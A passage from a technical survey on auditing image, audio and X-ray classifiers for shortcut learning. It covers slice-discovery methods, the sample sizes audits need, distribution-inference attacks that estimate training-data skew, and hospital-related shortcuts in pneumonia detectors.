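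To see which classifiers had learned the shortcut, they tested each one on clips with and without the second sound. The score is the average of the accuracy on the target class and the accuracy on all other clips, so guessing gives 50%. Without the second sound, the score fell from 85% to 58% for liquids, from 89% to 71% for birds, from 90% to 77% for cars and from 94% to 87% for applause. It stayed at about 80% for dogs, so the dog classifier had apparently not learned to use clocks, even at S = 1.

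To search for shortcuts, the method first masks short segments of an audio clip to find which ones most affect the classifier's output. It then keeps the most important tenth of the clip and silences the rest. Six audio-language models describe what remains, and a text model condenses the descriptions of 30 clips into a few concepts per class. A concept is kept if at least three of the six audio models support it.

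The method identified the right sound for three of the four learned shortcuts (laughter, male speech and speaking). For birds it returned "continuous sound", and a person would have to listen to the recordings to trace this to the wind. It did not report a clock for dogs. The auditor needs no list of suspected shortcuts and no access to the classifier's internals, but the shortcut must be audible and occur at identifiable moments. This rules out a constant hum or the tone of a particular microphone, which would be present in every segment.

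The method can also identify a sound that the classifier doesn't use. If laughter overlaps with applause, a segment that matters because of the applause will contain both. The audio models also had more chances to mention laughter in the clips that contained it than in the clean clips, whatever the classifier relied on. The clocks are the only control for this, because they occurred in the clips without becoming a shortcut. A stronger control would be to apply the method to the clips with laughter, using a classifier trained on clean data. If "laughter" still appeared among the concepts, it would have come from the clips, not the classifier.

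## Finding shortcuts from errors, and how many examples that takes

A classifier that uses gender to predict hair colour will make many of its mistakes on blond men and dark-haired women. An auditor who looks through the errors can therefore discover the shortcut without inspecting explanations or suspecting gender beforehand. The auditor needs held-out images (images not used in training) with correct hair-colour labels, but does not need gender labels. Researchers call a group of examples that share an attribute a slice, and they call the automated search for slices with many errors slice discovery. The search depends on examples that conflict with the shortcut, which become scarcer as the skew rises.

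### Early methods

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced a method that later work usually takes as its baseline. Domino first converts each held-out image into an embedding, a list of numbers, using CLIP, which represents images and text in the same space. It then fits a mixture model, which treats the images as coming from several overlapping clusters. For image i with embedding z_i, true label y_i and predicted label ŷ_i, the fit maximises

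Σ_i log Σ_j P(j) P(z_i | j) P(y_i | j)^γ P(ŷ_i | j)^γ,

where j runs over the clusters. A larger γ makes each cluster more uniform in its type of error, such as blond people classified as dark-haired, even if the images look less alike. Domino returns the clusters in which true and predicted labels differ most, and finds a phrase whose CLIP embedding matches each one.

The researchers tested Domino on 1,235 classifiers of photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings, each with a known weak slice. It found the slice in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Some slices came from rare subgroups or wrong labels, and others from a correlation of 0.2 to 0.8 between the target and another attribute. With balanced attributes, that range corresponds to S between 0.6 and 0.9.

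For the correlation slices in photographs, simply sorting the images by true and predicted label worked better than Domino's clustering. When the shortcut is strong, most people whom the classifier wrongly calls blond are women, and most of the blond people it misses are men, so the two types of error separate the two conflicting groups. Eyuboglu and colleagues found discovery hardest when slices were weak, but they did not test skews nearly strong enough to make conflicting examples scarce.

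Nam and colleagues had already used errors made during training. When a network learned the shortcut, its loss on aligned examples quickly fell towards zero. Its loss on conflicting examples rose at first, and began to fall only after the aligned loss was near zero. When the network ignored the shortcut, as it did when the task was to name colours and the digit was the shortcut, the two loss curves were almost the same. The gap between the curves therefore depends on how much the network relies on the shortcut, as well as on how skewed the data is.

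Plotting those curves requires knowing which examples conflict. To manage without this knowledge, Nam and colleagues trained one network to depend on the shortcut as much as possible. Its loss is (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability given to the correct label and q lies between 0 and 1. The gradient is the usual one multiplied by p^q, so examples that the network already finds easy get more influence. A second network, trained alongside it, gives each example the weight

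W = ℓ_B/(ℓ_B + ℓ_D),

where ℓ_B and ℓ_D are the example's ordinary losses in the biased network and the second network. An example with losses of 3 and 1 gets a weight of 0.75. The researchers used the weights to train a better classifier, but an auditor could also use them to choose which images to inspect.

### FACTS: amplify the shortcut, then cluster

Large networks can memorise their training data, which makes shortcuts hard to find from training errors. In *FACTS*, Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) trained an ordinary network on photographs in which 95% of the images with a given setting belonged to one class. Its accuracy on training images that fit this pattern differed by only 0.1 percentage points from its accuracy on those that did not, so its training errors gave almost no sign of the shortcut.

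FACTS therefore first trains another network that relies on the shortcut more heavily. It adds a strong penalty on large weights, λ‖W‖, to the usual loss. Memorising exceptions takes large weights, so the penalised network tends to learn a simple rule that fits the aligned images and fails on the conflicting ones. FACTS also samples the classes equally often during training, because otherwise the network might just predict the most common class.

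The method chooses the penalty λ without knowing the shortcut. It trains a network with each of several penalties and keeps the version of each network with the highest training accuracy. It then measures how much the probability that each network assigns to the correct label varies within each class, and selects the penalty with the largest average variance. A large variance suggests that the network is confidently right on some images in a class and confidently wrong on others. In the 95% experiment, the selected network's accuracy gap between aligned and conflicting training images was 23 points.

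The second stage of FACTS fits a separate mixture model with 36 clusters to the held-out images of each class. The model uses the amplified network's scores, which separate aligned from conflicting images, and CLIP embeddings, which help divide the conflicting images into recognisable kinds. FACTS then ranks the clusters by accuracy and shows the auditor the most typical images from the least accurate ones. In one dataset where most birds appeared on grass, it found clusters of birds on water and birds at sunset.

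That dataset was NICO++, with six classes and six settings, which make 30 conflicting combinations. The score is precision at 10. For each conflicting combination, it measures how many of the ten most typical images in the best-matching cluster belong to that combination. Failure Directions, the third method in the table, trains a linear classifier for each class to predict which images the original model will get wrong.

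| Method | 75% correlation | 90% correlation | 95% correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Domino | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Failure Directions | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, which have at most one conflicting combination per class, FACTS and Domino tied at 1.0 and 0.9.

On NICO++, Failure Directions cannot average more than 0.20, because it returns one list of ten images per class and those images are divided among five conflicting settings. Its score of 0.19 means that about 95% of the listed images were conflicting, compared with five sixths of all images in the test set. FACTS benefits from returning 36 clusters per class. If each cluster's ten images were drawn at random from the class, the best match would still average about 0.44. FACTS does better than that, but by less than its lead over Domino suggests.

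Discovery scores were also equal or slightly higher at higher skew, but they were measured on a test set that contained 50 images of every combination regardless of the training skew, so there were always enough counterexamples to find. The validation set had the same skew as the training set. At 95% skew, its 1,979 images included only about three of each conflicting combination, so precision at 10 on such data could not exceed roughly 0.3.

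Yenamandra and colleagues also ranked the skewed training images by the probability the amplified network gave the correct label, lowest first, and measured how well this put conflicting images at the top. Average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, fell from 0.41 at 90% correlation to 0.31 at 95%. A random order would score about 0.10 and 0.06. The network therefore beat chance by a larger factor at the higher skew, but an auditor working through its list would come across more images that don't conflict.

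### Why amplification helps the auditor

The amplified network is a worse classifier than the original, but it does not need to be deployed. Its extra errors mark conflicting images that the original may have memorised. At 95% correlation, an ordinary network's ranking had an average precision of only 0.14. Amplifying with Nam and colleagues' loss gave 0.13, which was no improvement on these data. Replacing the amplified network's scores with an ordinary network's in the clustering stage lowered precision at 10 from 0.62 to 0.36.

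However, the errors come from the amplified network, not the original one being audited. For some conflicting images that the original network classified correctly, heat maps highlighted the object in that network and the background in the amplified one. Amplification can therefore reveal a shortcut that is present in the training data but that the original network uses only slightly. An auditor who finds a suspicious cluster still has to measure the original network's accuracy on it. The method also requires the training data and the means to retrain, and it assumes that no image contains more than one shortcut.

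### Newer methods

*ViG-Bias* (Marani, Hanini and colleagues, 2024) added attribution maps to Domino, FACTS and a method based on captions. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) compared its own method with ViG-Bias on the same NICO++ data. At the three correlation strengths, ViG-Bias reached a precision of 0.60, 0.67 and 0.65, and ConceptScope reached 0.73, 0.73 and 0.74.

ConceptScope looks for skews in the training images rather than in a classifier's errors. It breaks CLIP's activations into many separate visual features and flags those that are unusually strong in a class's training images but not needed to recognise the class. In ImageNet, for example, about 75% of the leatherback turtles are on beaches. The method can find a skew without any conflicting examples, but its precision scores do not measure whether a classifier relies on the attribute. To examine reliance, ConceptScope also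 divides test images by the strength of their core and incidental features. Across 34 ImageNet classifiers, accuracy was generally highest when both were strong, followed by images where only the core feature was strong, then only the incidental feature, then neither. Dividing the images this way gives an auditor an approximate set of conflicting images without annotations.

Clusters also need an explanation, which often comes from a separate captioning model that has no access to the classifier's internal calculations. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using classifiers that first predict named concepts, such as "dark skin", and then derive the label from them. The method changes one predicted concept at a time to find which ones most affect the errors, and then clusters the errors by those concepts. The explanation therefore comes from the classifier's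 own calculations, but the method works only if the classifier is built this way and the shortcut is among its concepts.

At the other extreme, *UNBOX* (2026) needs only a classifier's output probabilities. Retraining with groups based on UNBOX's descriptions gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.6% on Waterbirds. However, such results come from a narrow set of tests. *GH-ESD* (2025), which extends slice discovery to locating objects within images, notes that most existing benchmarks use simplified correlations like those in Waterbirds, CelebA and NICO++.

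### How many held-out images an audit needs

Suppose an auditor has 2,000 held-out images with the same skew as the training set. About 2,000(1 − S) of them conflict. If the classifier gets 60% of m conflicting images right, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 √(0.6 × 0.4/m).

The table gives this margin. Its last three columns are for a classifier that correctly labels 99% of aligned images and 40% of conflicting ones.

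| S | Conflicting images | Margin at 60% accuracy (points) | Overall accuracy | Total errors | Share of errors on conflicting images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 500 | ±4 | 84% | 315 | 95% |
| 0.90 | 200 | ±7 | 93% | 138 | 87% |
| 0.95 | 100 | ±10 | 96% | 79 | 76% |
| 0.99 | 20 | ±21 | 98% | 32 | 38% |

The same fault lowers overall accuracy by about 15 points at S = 0.75 but by only 0.6 points at S = 0.99. At the higher skew, a developer examining the errors would also see mostly aligned images, perhaps misclassified because of blur, poor lighting or wrong labels.

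Estimates for separate groups are even less certain. At S = 0.99, the 20 conflicting images would include about ten blond men and ten dark-haired women, so the margin for each group would be about 30 points. Reducing the overall margin to 5 points takes about 370 conflicting images. A random sample would need about 3,700 images to include that many at S = 0.90, and about 37,000 at S = 0.99.

Detecting a severe fault takes far fewer images than measuring it, if the auditor can label the attribute. On 20 conflicting images, a classifier with a 1% error rate would make two or more errors less than 2% of the time, while one with a 60% error rate would make about 12. Even at S = 0.99, a sample of 2,000 images would include about 20 conflicting ones, so an auditor who suspected gender could expose the fault. An auditor with no suspicion would have to notice that 12 of 32 errors had something in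 common, and those 12 would probably include both blond men and dark-haired women.

The table uses a fixed accuracy of 40% on conflicting images, but in practice this accuracy falls as the skew rises. Nam and colleagues measured the fall with coloured digits and with CIFAR-10 photographs in which each kind of object was paired with a type of image corruption. Applying their accuracies to 2,000 held-out images gives the expected number of errors on conflicting images.

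| Aligned share | Digits: accuracy on conflicting | Digits: conflicting errors | Photographs: accuracy on conflicting | Photographs: conflicting errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75% | 25 | 39% | 61 |
| 98% | 58% | 17 | 23% | 31 |
| 99% | 45% | 11 | 14% | 17 |
| 99.5% | 28% | 7 | 11% | 9 |

The classifiers got worse at every step, yet the auditor would see fewer of the errors that reveal the shortcut. A sample of n images contains about n(1 − S)e such errors, where 1 − S is the share of conflicting images and e is the error rate on them. At low skew, e may be too small to notice. At very high skew, the errors become rare because 1 − S keeps shrinking and e cannot rise above 1. Errors should be most informative at an intermediate skew that depends on the task.

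A random sample of n images contains no conflicting examples with probability Sⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one, an auditor needs 29 images at S = 0.90, 59 at S = 0.95, 299 at S = 0.99 and about 3,000 at S = 0.999. Test sets for medical audits can be small. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) tests its method on a collapsed-lung classifier with a planted link to support devices, using 300 test images at a time. At S = 0.99, a sample of that size would contain three conflicting X-rays on average, and none 5% of the time. The researchers resampled the data 100 times, which makes their evaluation less dependent on any one sample.

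### When the association is perfect

At S = 1, Sⁿ equals 1 for every n, so a larger sample of the same kind does not help. If every blond person is a woman and every dark-haired person is a man, a perfect hair-colour classifier and a perfect gender classifier give the same answer on every image, and neither makes any errors. Amplifying the shortcut does not help either, because the amplified network has no conflicting images to get wrong.

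Seo and colleagues trained classifiers on four such datasets and tested them on both kinds of image. The table also gives results for Nam and colleagues' reweighting method and for training with edited counterexamples. All figures are percentages.

| Target and shortcut | Ordinary training: aligned | Ordinary training: conflicting | Reweighting: conflicting | Edited images added: conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
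| Digit, colour | 100.0 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 91.3 |
| Age, gender | 99.3 | 38.0 | 39.5 | 62.5 |
| Cat or dog, fur colour | 97.3 | 20.0 | 30.4 | 59.0 |
| Bird, background | 95.1 | 21.7 | 39.9 | 58.3 |

Reweighting barely helped with digits and faces, because the training data had no conflicting examples to emphasise. It helped more with birds, but accuracy on aligned bird images fell to 83%.

The same study compared two ways of naming the shortcut on the face dataset, where most young people were women and most old people were men. One method, from *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023), collects common words from captions of misclassified images. When 5% of images conflicted with this pattern, its top words were "man" for the young and "woman" for the old, correctly identifying both conflicting groups. At 1%, it still found "man" for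 the young but gave "hat" for the old. With no conflicting images, it returned "glasses" and "jugglings", presumably because the only errors left were on images that fit the pattern.

Seo and colleagues' method instead looks for the attribute in the training data. A vision-language model lists keywords for every training image. The method keeps a keyword for a class if the class is more common among images with that keyword than in the whole dataset, and selects the one that has the highest mutual information with the class. It returned "woman" for the young class and "man" for the old class at all three levels. The association is easiest to find at S = 1, where error-based methods have no useful errors to analyze.

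As with *UNMASK*'s text patterns, an association in the data does not prove that the classifier uses the keyword. The statistics also cannot show which attribute is the shortcut, because at S = 1 age and gender carry the same information about the label. Seo and colleagues exclude the word for the class itself, but their method could still select a core feature such as wrinkles.

To tell which of the two attributes a classifier relies on, an auditor needs images in which they disagree. If the auditor can collect real ones, a few are often enough to expose a severe fault. A classifier with 40% accuracy on blond men has only about a 1% chance of classifying all five correctly in a random sample of five. But the auditor must know which combination of attributes to look for, and some combinations are hard to find.

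Editing an existing image can supply a missing combination of attributes while keeping most of the picture the same. For example, a text-guided editor might turn a young woman into a young man or an old woman. Generating a new image from a caption gives less control, since pose and camera angle may also change. When Seo and colleagues added edited faces to the training data, accuracy averaged over aligned and conflicting images rose from 69% to 81%. Adding generated faces instead lowered it to 62%. Accuracy was still 80% when they cut the edited dataset to the original size, so the improvement did not come from having more images. The comparison concerned training, but unrealistic images could also mislead an audit.

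Counterexamples also help in deciding when to stop training. Seo and colleagues normally chose the version of each network that did best on held-out data with the same skew as the training data. When they instead chose the version that did best on conflicting test images, the networks trained with edited images gained about 9 to 11 points of accuracy on those images for faces, pets and birds. Part of that gain comes from choosing and scoring on the same images, but held-out data without any conflicting examples could not have shown which version relied least on the shortcut.

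## Inferring the training distribution from the model alone

Seo and colleagues could find the shortcut at a skew of 1 because they had the training images to search. An auditor who has only the finished classifier may want to know how skewed its training data were, for instance to check a developer's claim that the data were balanced. Researchers call this task distribution inference or property inference. Most study it as an attack on the data's owner, so their papers call whoever does the inferring an attacker.

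*Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (Suri and Evans, 2021) defines the task as a game. A trainer tosses a coin to choose between two candidate compositions, such as 50% women and 80% women, then draws a dataset with that composition and trains a model on it. The attacker receives either the model itself or only the ability to send it inputs, and guesses which composition the trainer used. An attacker who learned nothing from the model would be right half the time.

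### Shadow models

The usual method is to train shadow models on data of known composition and learn to infer the composition from the models. For a hair-colour classifier, an auditor would first collect photographs with known hair colour and gender and draw training sets from them at several skews. The auditor then trains many models on each kind of set, using the audited classifier's design and settings, because random starting weights make even two models trained on the same photographs differ. Each shadow model is represented by a list of numbers, either its weights or its outputs on a fixed set of images. The auditor trains a second classifier, the meta-classifier, to predict the skew from this list, then uses it to estimate the skew in the audited model's training data from that model's own list.

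Suri and Evans also tried two tests that need less computation. The loss test measures the model's accuracy on data of each candidate composition and picks the composition with the higher accuracy. The threshold test uses a small number of shadow models to find an accuracy level that separates models trained on one composition from models trained on the other. *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (2022) adds a test that compares the model's output probabilities with those of shadow models trained on each composition.

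The auditor can sample many outputs from a text-generating model and count how many have the property, as *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) describes. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) instead trains shadow models and uses word frequencies in their output as the list of numbers. A classifier outputs only labels or probabilities, so the auditor has no generated samples to count.

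### What the label correlations already reveal

In *Correlation Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, Creţu, Guépin and de Montjoye (2021) try to infer the correlation between two of a model's inputs, X₁ and X₂. If X₁ measures hair colour and X₂ is gender, this correlation is closely related to the skew. Their attacker knows how each variable is distributed on its own and, in the main version, how strongly each input correlates with the label Y. They argue that the correlations with Y are rarely secret, since the model's purpose is to predict Y from the inputs.

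That knowledge alone limits the answer, because three correlations cannot take any values at all. Write a for the correlation of X₁ with Y, b for that of X₂ with Y, and c for the unknown correlation of X₁ with X₂. No weighted sum of the three variables can have a negative variance, which requires

1 + 2abc − a² − b² − c² ≥ 0.

Solving for c gives

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) ≤ c ≤ ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

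Suppose measured hair colour correlates with the label "blond" at 0.9, and gender correlates with it at 0.8, which corresponds to S = 0.9 when both attributes are balanced. Then ab is 0.72, the square root is 0.26, and c must lie between 0.46 and 0.98. The same limits follow if each variable is an arrow and each correlation is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. Hair colour is 26° from the label and gender is 37° from it, so the two must be between 11° and 63° apart. In Creţu and colleagues' notation, with a = cos θ₁ and b = cos θ₂, the limits are cos(θ₁ + θ₂) and cos(θ₁ − θ₂).

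Creţu and colleagues divide the range from −1 to 1 into three equal bins and ask the attacker to name the one that contains c. In the example, every possible value of c falls in the top bin, so the attacker is certain to be right without seeing the model. If both inputs were uncorrelated with the label, c could fall anywhere in the range. Averaged over all combinations of a and b, guessing from the label correlations was right 56% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. This is the baseline for measuring how much access to the model helps.

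### What access to the model adds

Linear regression shows why a model would add anything. If every variable has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the fitted weights are

w₁ = (a − bc)/(1 − c²) and w₂ = (b − ac)/(1 − c²).

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, the weights are 0.67 and 0.32 if c = 0.72, but 0.90 and 0 if c = 0.89. An attacker who knows a and b and can see the weights can therefore work out c.

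For other models, Creţu and colleagues use shadow models trained entirely on synthetic data. They draw thousands of correlation matrices that agree with the known label correlations and cover the possible values of the other correlations. They generate a dataset from each matrix using a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that also reproduces each variable's known distribution. They train one shadow model per dataset, 5,000 for small problems, and measure its confidence on 100 synthetic query records. The meta-classifier learns to predict the bin from those 100 numbers.

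With two inputs, the attack was right 95.6% of the time on logistic regression and 82.3% on a small multilayer perceptron. Creţu and colleagues suggest that the perceptron was harder to attack because training can end in many different solutions, so shadow models resemble the target less. The attack also became less accurate with more inputs, because more correlations were unknown. With nine inputs, it was right 58.2% of the time on logistic regression, compared with 49.3% for the baseline.

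They then used three real datasets, covering football players, crime in US communities, and molecules classified as musks or non-musks. Each target model had three inputs chosen at random from the dataset and was trained on about 2,000 records. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses, including results for a version of the task with five bins.

| Dataset | Bins | Guess from label correlations | Attack on logistic regression | Attack on perceptron |
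|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football players | 3 | 60.2 | 91.2 | 78.8 |
| Communities | 3 | 73.6 | 86.0 | 75.6 |
| Musk | 3 | 67.8 | 82.0 | 56.3 |
| Football players | 5 | 29.4 | 79.1 | 61.2 |
| Communities | 5 | 27.6 | 70.6 | 56.0 |
| Musk | 5 | 28.7 | 72.0 | 41.7 |

The logistic regressions clearly leaked information. The evidence for perceptrons is weaker, since with three bins the attack barely beat the baseline on one dataset and did worse on another. The three-bin baseline is strong because it usually picks the middle bin, and most real correlations are close to zero. Creţu and colleagues added the five-bin task to remove this advantage, but they may have overcorrected. In that task, the baseline often chooses at random among the three middle bins, and an attacker who always chose the central one would probably do better than 29%.

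The five bins are also wide. With balanced attributes, the correlation is 2S − 1, so the top bin, from 0.6 to 1, covers every skew S from 0.8 to 1. Even a method that always picked the right bin could not distinguish S = 0.9 from S = 0.99.

### Why differential privacy does not prevent it

Differential privacy guarantees that no single record can change the trained model by much. Developers usually achieve it by adding noise during training. A parameter ε sets the strength of the guarantee, with smaller values meaning more noise. This protects individuals well, but removing one person from a dataset of 1,000 hardly changes a correlation in the data, so a model can satisfy the guarantee and still reflect the correlation.

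Creţu and colleagues confirmed this by training 1,000 private logistic regressions at each of several values of ε. The attack worked when the models were accurate, and noise strong enough to reduce it to the baseline also made the models useless. Restricting the attacker's access did little to stop the attack. With two inputs, five queries worked almost as well as 100, and revealing only labels, without confidence scores, lowered the attack's accuracy from 96.0% to 90.8%.

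### How far apart two compositions must be

Suri and Evans measured how different two training sets must be before an attacker can tell them apart. They varied one group's share of the data while keeping dataset size and label balance fixed, so their experiments concern under-representation more than skew. They trained the meta-classifiers on 800 shadow models per composition. The table shows the smallest difference in the group's share that the best of their three methods detected with at least 75% accuracy. The last column gives the root-mean-square error of meta-classifiers that estimated the share directly.

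| Data and task | Group | Smallest difference detected | Typical error of direct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records, income | Women | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| Census records, income | White people | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| CelebA, smiling | Women | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| CelebA, gender | Old or young people | 0.6 | 0.22 |
| Hand X-rays, age | Female patients | 0.2 | 0.03 |

Always answering 0.5 would give a typical error of 0.32 on the first four rows and 0.20 on the last, where the shares ran only from 0.2 to 0.8. Compared with this baseline, the estimate for white people in the census data is almost worthless, while the one for X-rays is very good. Suri and Evans do not know why the X-ray models leaked so much more.

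Someone who saw the sex recorded in one randomly chosen training record could distinguish two training sets whose shares of women differ by 0.5 with 75% accuracy. Attacking the smile classifiers with hundreds of shadow models therefore revealed about as much as seeing one record. For the X-ray classifiers, the equivalent is about 11 records. Suri and Evans also express leakage as a number of records, but their formula for comparing two shares relies on a loose bound and gives figures that are too low. By that formula, 42 records would be enough to distinguish 50% from 52% with 95% accuracy, whereas an ordinary statistical test needs about 6,800.

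An earlier attack on the census data distinguished training sets with 38% women from those with 65% women 97% of the time, and Suri and Evans nearly matched that accuracy when they copied its design. Accuracy fell to 62% once they made sure that the attacker and trainer shared no records and that the two kinds of dataset had the same size and label balance. The original meta-classifier had apparently been detecting differences other than the proportion of women.

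Attackers could more easily detect when a group was completely absent. On the census data, they could nearly always distinguish a training set of only men or only women from one with both. Sex is an input to the census model, and an input that never varies probably leaves a distinctive trace in the weights. On CelebA, where the network must infer gender from the image, attackers were far from perfect at detecting that one gender was missing.

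### Reading the strength of a skew from the weights

Serna, DeAlcala and colleagues (2021), in *IFBiD*, come closer to measuring skew itself. They trained 48,000 networks on coloured digits at four levels of association between digit and colour. Each digit had a usual colour that varied randomly, with less variation at the stronger levels. Given only the networks' weights, their meta-classifier distinguished the strongest level from the weakest more than 99% of the time. It identified the correct level out of four about 70% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. About 100 shadow models were enough for 90% accuracy on the two-level task.

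These networks relied heavily on colour. Their average accuracy on randomly coloured digits was 84%, 75%, 61% and 45% from the weakest level to the strongest. An auditor who could recolour digits might have been able to rank the networks by that test alone, without training any shadow models. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the meta-classifier detected the composition of the data or the reliance on colour that it caused.

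In *Unraveling Machine Behavior by Multi-Level Bias Analysis and Detection* (Serna, Morales and Fierrez, 2026), a follow-up with more than 127,000 models, detection became steadily less accurate as the training data approached balance. Stronger skew is also easier to detect with *UNMASK*'s search of the training data, but not with the methods that depend on errors. To audit the model alone, the auditor needs enough conflicting examples to build the balanced training sets for comparison, but their scarcity in the original data does not directly hinder the audit.

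### Composition and reliance

The regression formula above shows that a skew can be estimated even when the model does not rely on the skewed attribute. Suppose an auditor finds a weight of 0.90 on hair colour and 0 on gender, so the model does not rely on gender. If the auditor knows from another source that hair colour and gender have a correlation of 0.89 in the training data, the correlation between gender and the label must be 0.9 × 0.89 = 0.80, which means a skew of 0.9. Without that outside knowledge, the same weights fit any skew from 0.5 to 0.95.

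The skew is similarly uncertain when a model relies heavily on the shortcut. For example, weights of 0.3 on hair colour and 0.6 on gender fit a skew of 0.80 if the two inputs are uncorrelated, but 0.92 if their correlation is 0.8.

Creţu and colleagues' results show that a model can leak information about its training data without relying usefully on the inputs concerned. When neither input was appreciably correlated with the label, the attack on logistic regression was still right 47% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing. This is probably because chance gives both inputs small weights, which tend to have opposite signs when the inputs are strongly correlated. Suri and Evans found that the early, convolutional layers of a smile classifier revealed more about the share of women in the training data than the later layers, which turn features into a decision. This fits the distinction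 between encoding an attribute and relying on it, although they did not measure reliance.

Where a model fits well can also reveal its training data. *Distribution inference risks* (2022) traces leakage to several sources. Naidu (2026), in *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, lists them as the learned relation between features and label, wrong assumptions built into the model, and limited data, which can make the model perform poorly on a rare group.

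Naidu tries to connect leakage to fairness by showing that the attacker's advantage is at most ΔW. Here Δ is the larger of two gaps between groups, one in the true positive rate and one in the false positive rate, and W, between 0 and 1, measures how differently the two candidate datasets are composed. Under this bound, a model with neither gap would reveal nothing. However, the proof compares one model's rate of positive answers on two populations, whereas the game involves two models trained on different data. The proof covers an attacker who looks only at that rate. Naidu did not test the defence against meta-classifiers, which can use any pattern in the outputs or weights.

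### What the auditor must already have

The auditor needs data from the same population as the training set, with the shortcut attribute labelled. Creţu and colleagues avoid needing such data by using synthetic records, but their method works on tables with a few columns, and they still assume that the attacker knows each column's distribution. They show that an attacker could estimate how each column correlates with the label by sending the model random records and correlating its predictions with the inputs. Because the columns in these records are uncorrelated with each other, this measures how much the model relies on each column, and it would miss a skew that doesn't affect the model's predictions.

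The auditor also needs to know the training recipe, including the architecture and training time. Serna and colleagues' detector accepts only networks with exactly the same architecture as its shadow models, and *Dissecting Distribution Inference* notes that most research assumes a shared architecture. In the four-point example of statistical skew, changing gender shifts the score by 2.2 both after very long training at S = 0.9 and after training at S = 0.99 that stops at t = 4.4. An auditor who measured only this shift and did not know when training stopped could not tell which value of S produced it.

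Finally, training hundreds or thousands of models can take too much compute. Serna and colleagues' digit networks, with about 50,000 weights each, needed little, but a large system trained from scratch would require a prohibitive amount. *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025) looks for ways to reduce the compute needed for shadow models.

Distribution inference is worth doing only when the question is about the training data themselves, because testing the model on labelled photographs of all four groups measures reliance with far less effort. Naidu gives the example of checking whether a deployed model was trained on gender-balanced or mostly male data.

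### The risk to the data's owner

A successful audit of this kind also reveals information that the owner did not agree to disclose. Naidu gives the example of a competitor who learns from a shop's recommendation model whether its customers are mostly young. Creţu and colleagues imagine a scoring model for depression that reveals a link between living in the inner city and drug use among the patients. Leaving the sensitive attribute out of the data does not prevent such disclosure, because other attributes correlate with it. Similarly, *QuanText* (2026) notes that changing only the secret proportion in released text fails to hide it if related attributes still reveal it.

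*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) considers the risk to privacy small, because a property of a whole dataset is not a fact about any one person. It makes an exception for federated learning, in which many devices train a model together. If one participant's data come from a single phone, a property of that dataset describes the phone's owner.

Creţu and colleagues show that correlations inferred for a whole dataset can also help an attacker guess facts about individuals. They used these correlations to predict a missing attribute of football players whose other attributes the attacker knew. The prediction fell in the right third of the range 49.8% of the time, compared with 46.5% for the best earlier method and 35.3% for a guess from the attribute's overall distribution. The gain over earlier methods is small, but the attacker needed no real records beyond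 each player's partial one.

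## Shortcuts found in medical and deployed systems

In most of the experiments above, researchers planted the shortcut or set the skew themselves. Researchers have also found shortcuts in classifiers trained on ordinary hospital data. These cases differ in how people noticed the shortcut and in how strong the evidence is that the classifier relied on it.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Radiology reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH ones, so knowing the hospital made the label much easier to guess. They then tested the networks on X-rays from a third source, Indiana University.

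A network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals. Ranking patients by hospital alone would have given 0.861. Within a single hospital, where this ranking is useless, the network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, about the same as networks trained on one hospital's data. On the Indiana X-rays it scored 0.815, while the single-hospital networks scored 0.756 and 0.725, so pooling the data did no visible harm there. However, the 0.931 would have misled anyone deciding whether to use the network elsewhere.

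After the outside test revealed the gap, Zech and colleagues checked whether a network could identify the hospital an X-ray came from. It did so for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right helped, but most parts of the image were enough on their own. A network could also distinguish Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored one department's images with inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they reviewed the images afterwards. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so even a classifier built for one hospital could use the department as a shortcut.

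To test whether the difference in prevalence caused the classifier to rely on the hospital, the researchers drew five sets of 10,000 patients from each hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. The second column of the table shows the score, calculated separately, for predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC from hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
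|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became more predictive of pneumonia, the network did better on the hospitals it was trained on and worse in Indiana. The improvement is clear, but the decline rests on only 39 pneumonia cases in Indiana, and the confidence intervals for 0.641 and 0.732 overlap.

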